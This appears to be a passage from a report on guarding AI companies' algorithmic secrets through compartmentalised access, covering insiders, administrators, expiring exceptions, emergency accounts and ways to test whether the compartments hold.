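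A company cannot remove knowledge from someone who changes teams. RAND's ISL5 includes a cooling-off period before people move between the most sensitive compartments, which helps with secrets that go out of date quickly. After three months, someone will have forgotten some exact settings but will probably remember which approaches worked and which failed.

People also learn things that access lists don't cover. Pistillo and colleagues point out that official definitions of insider access can include a "special understanding" of an organisation, which could help someone exploit its weaknesses. For example, a data curator might know that the training team always answers urgent requests on Friday afternoons without checking them. Pistillo and colleagues also note that past insiders worked at highly secure American agencies with access to classified defence and intelligence information. Strict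 compartments evidently did not prevent those cases, though they may have limited what each person could take.

Managers and administrators can undo much of the benefit of dividing the recipe. In the earlier example, a company divided its recipe into ten parts and only five people knew them all, which gave a 0.5% chance of losing the full recipe in a year. Suppose 12 administrators can also open every file. Then 17 people could reveal the whole recipe, and the chance rises to 1.7% if each administrator is as likely to leak as anyone else. An estimate based on an access list that left out the administrators would still be 0.5%.

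At ISL4, RAND proposes that the operating system separate the compartments, so that even an administrator in one cannot read another's files. Separate encryption keys could let someone repair a server without being able to read what it stores. The company still has to trust whoever manages the keys, but it could divide that job between people.

Research managers' knowledge is harder to limit, because somebody has to decide which techniques to combine in the next large run. RAND advises companies to organise work so that few people need access to several sensitive compartments, but does not explain how to plan a training run that way. The planners could compare techniques by how much compute each saves, without learning how they work. That would fail when two techniques interfere with each other, because somebody would need to understand both to find out why.

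### Exceptions, old permissions and emergencies

Every access system needs exceptions, and each one can outlast its purpose. Suppose a company has ten compartments with 50 people on each list, or 500 permissions. If each compartment's owner grants one temporary exception a month and nobody ends them, the company will have 120 extra permissions after a year, an increase of 24%. Setting an end date when the owner approves each exception would prevent most of this growth. RAND's ISL3 requires a documented approval process for temporary exceptions and regular comparisons between the lists and people's actual access.

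The more often the company makes these comparisons, the fewer outdated permissions it will have. If ten people a year stop working on a project but keep their access until the next annual review, they will keep it for six months on average, so about five people will have outdated access at any time. Monthly reviews would reduce this to fewer than one. Linking the access list directly to staff records could remove access the same day, as long as managers promptly report when people change projects.

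Emergencies are harder because a delay can be very expensive. If a training run costs $10 million a day and fails at night, a six-hour wait for an authorised engineer costs $2.5 million. At ISL5, RAND would allow no exceptions even when systems are down. A company at a lower level could instead prepare emergency accounts. Two people would have to open one together, the system would alert the security team immediately, and access would end after a few hours. This arrangement is inferred from RAND's just-in-time and two-person controls.

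The company should then review what happened and remove the cause if it can. Frequent use of the emergency account to fix failed runs would suggest that the compartment has too few engineers on call. Adding two engineers to its list would probably be safer than letting a different outsider in every week.

### Testing a boundary

*AI Integrity* describes the protection of algorithmic secrets as significantly underdeveloped. A company therefore cannot yet rely on an established test, but it can still check whether its compartments work as intended.

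The easiest check is to compare each compartment's list of approved accounts with the accounts that can open its files, including those of administrators, contractors and AI agents. Any account that can open the files but is not on the list is a fault. The company can also remove a test account from the list and measure how long every connected system, search index and backup takes to block it.

A stronger test would give specialists Dr Chen's account and ask them to obtain the recipe. They could look for stray copies, open links and other accounts to take over. At ISL4, RAND includes independent assessments of each compartment, which check for wrong settings and unofficial routes between compartments. Outside attackers can also test a company's wider defences. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, OpenAI announced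 in November 2026 that researchers from Cathedral Systems would use OpenAI's models to challenge its security.

Testers should record both whether they succeeded and whether the monitoring detected them. Even if the monitoring detected all 30 attempts, it could still miss up to about 10% of similar ones. An insider who copies one page a month might also behave quite differently from a team with a week to finish its test.

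The summaries need a separate test, because the boundary is of little use if someone can work out the secret from approved documents. The company could give a year's worth of ALPINE summaries to a capable researcher who has never worked on the recipe and ask them to reconstruct it. If the researcher recovered a setting that saved a lot of compute, the summary writers would need to leave out more. If the researcher recovered nothing, the company should ask Dr Chen whether the summaries had answered her questions.

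Testers could also telephone members of the compartment, posing as a colleague from another office, and ask for a restricted detail. The company should warn staff that it runs such tests and use the results to train people rather than punish them, since people who expect punishment will hide their mistakes.

Finally, the company should measure how long ordinary access requests take. If the official route takes four days and messaging a friend takes four minutes, some researchers will message the friend. The access records would then show very few transfers between compartments, and the company might wrongly conclude that the boundary was working.
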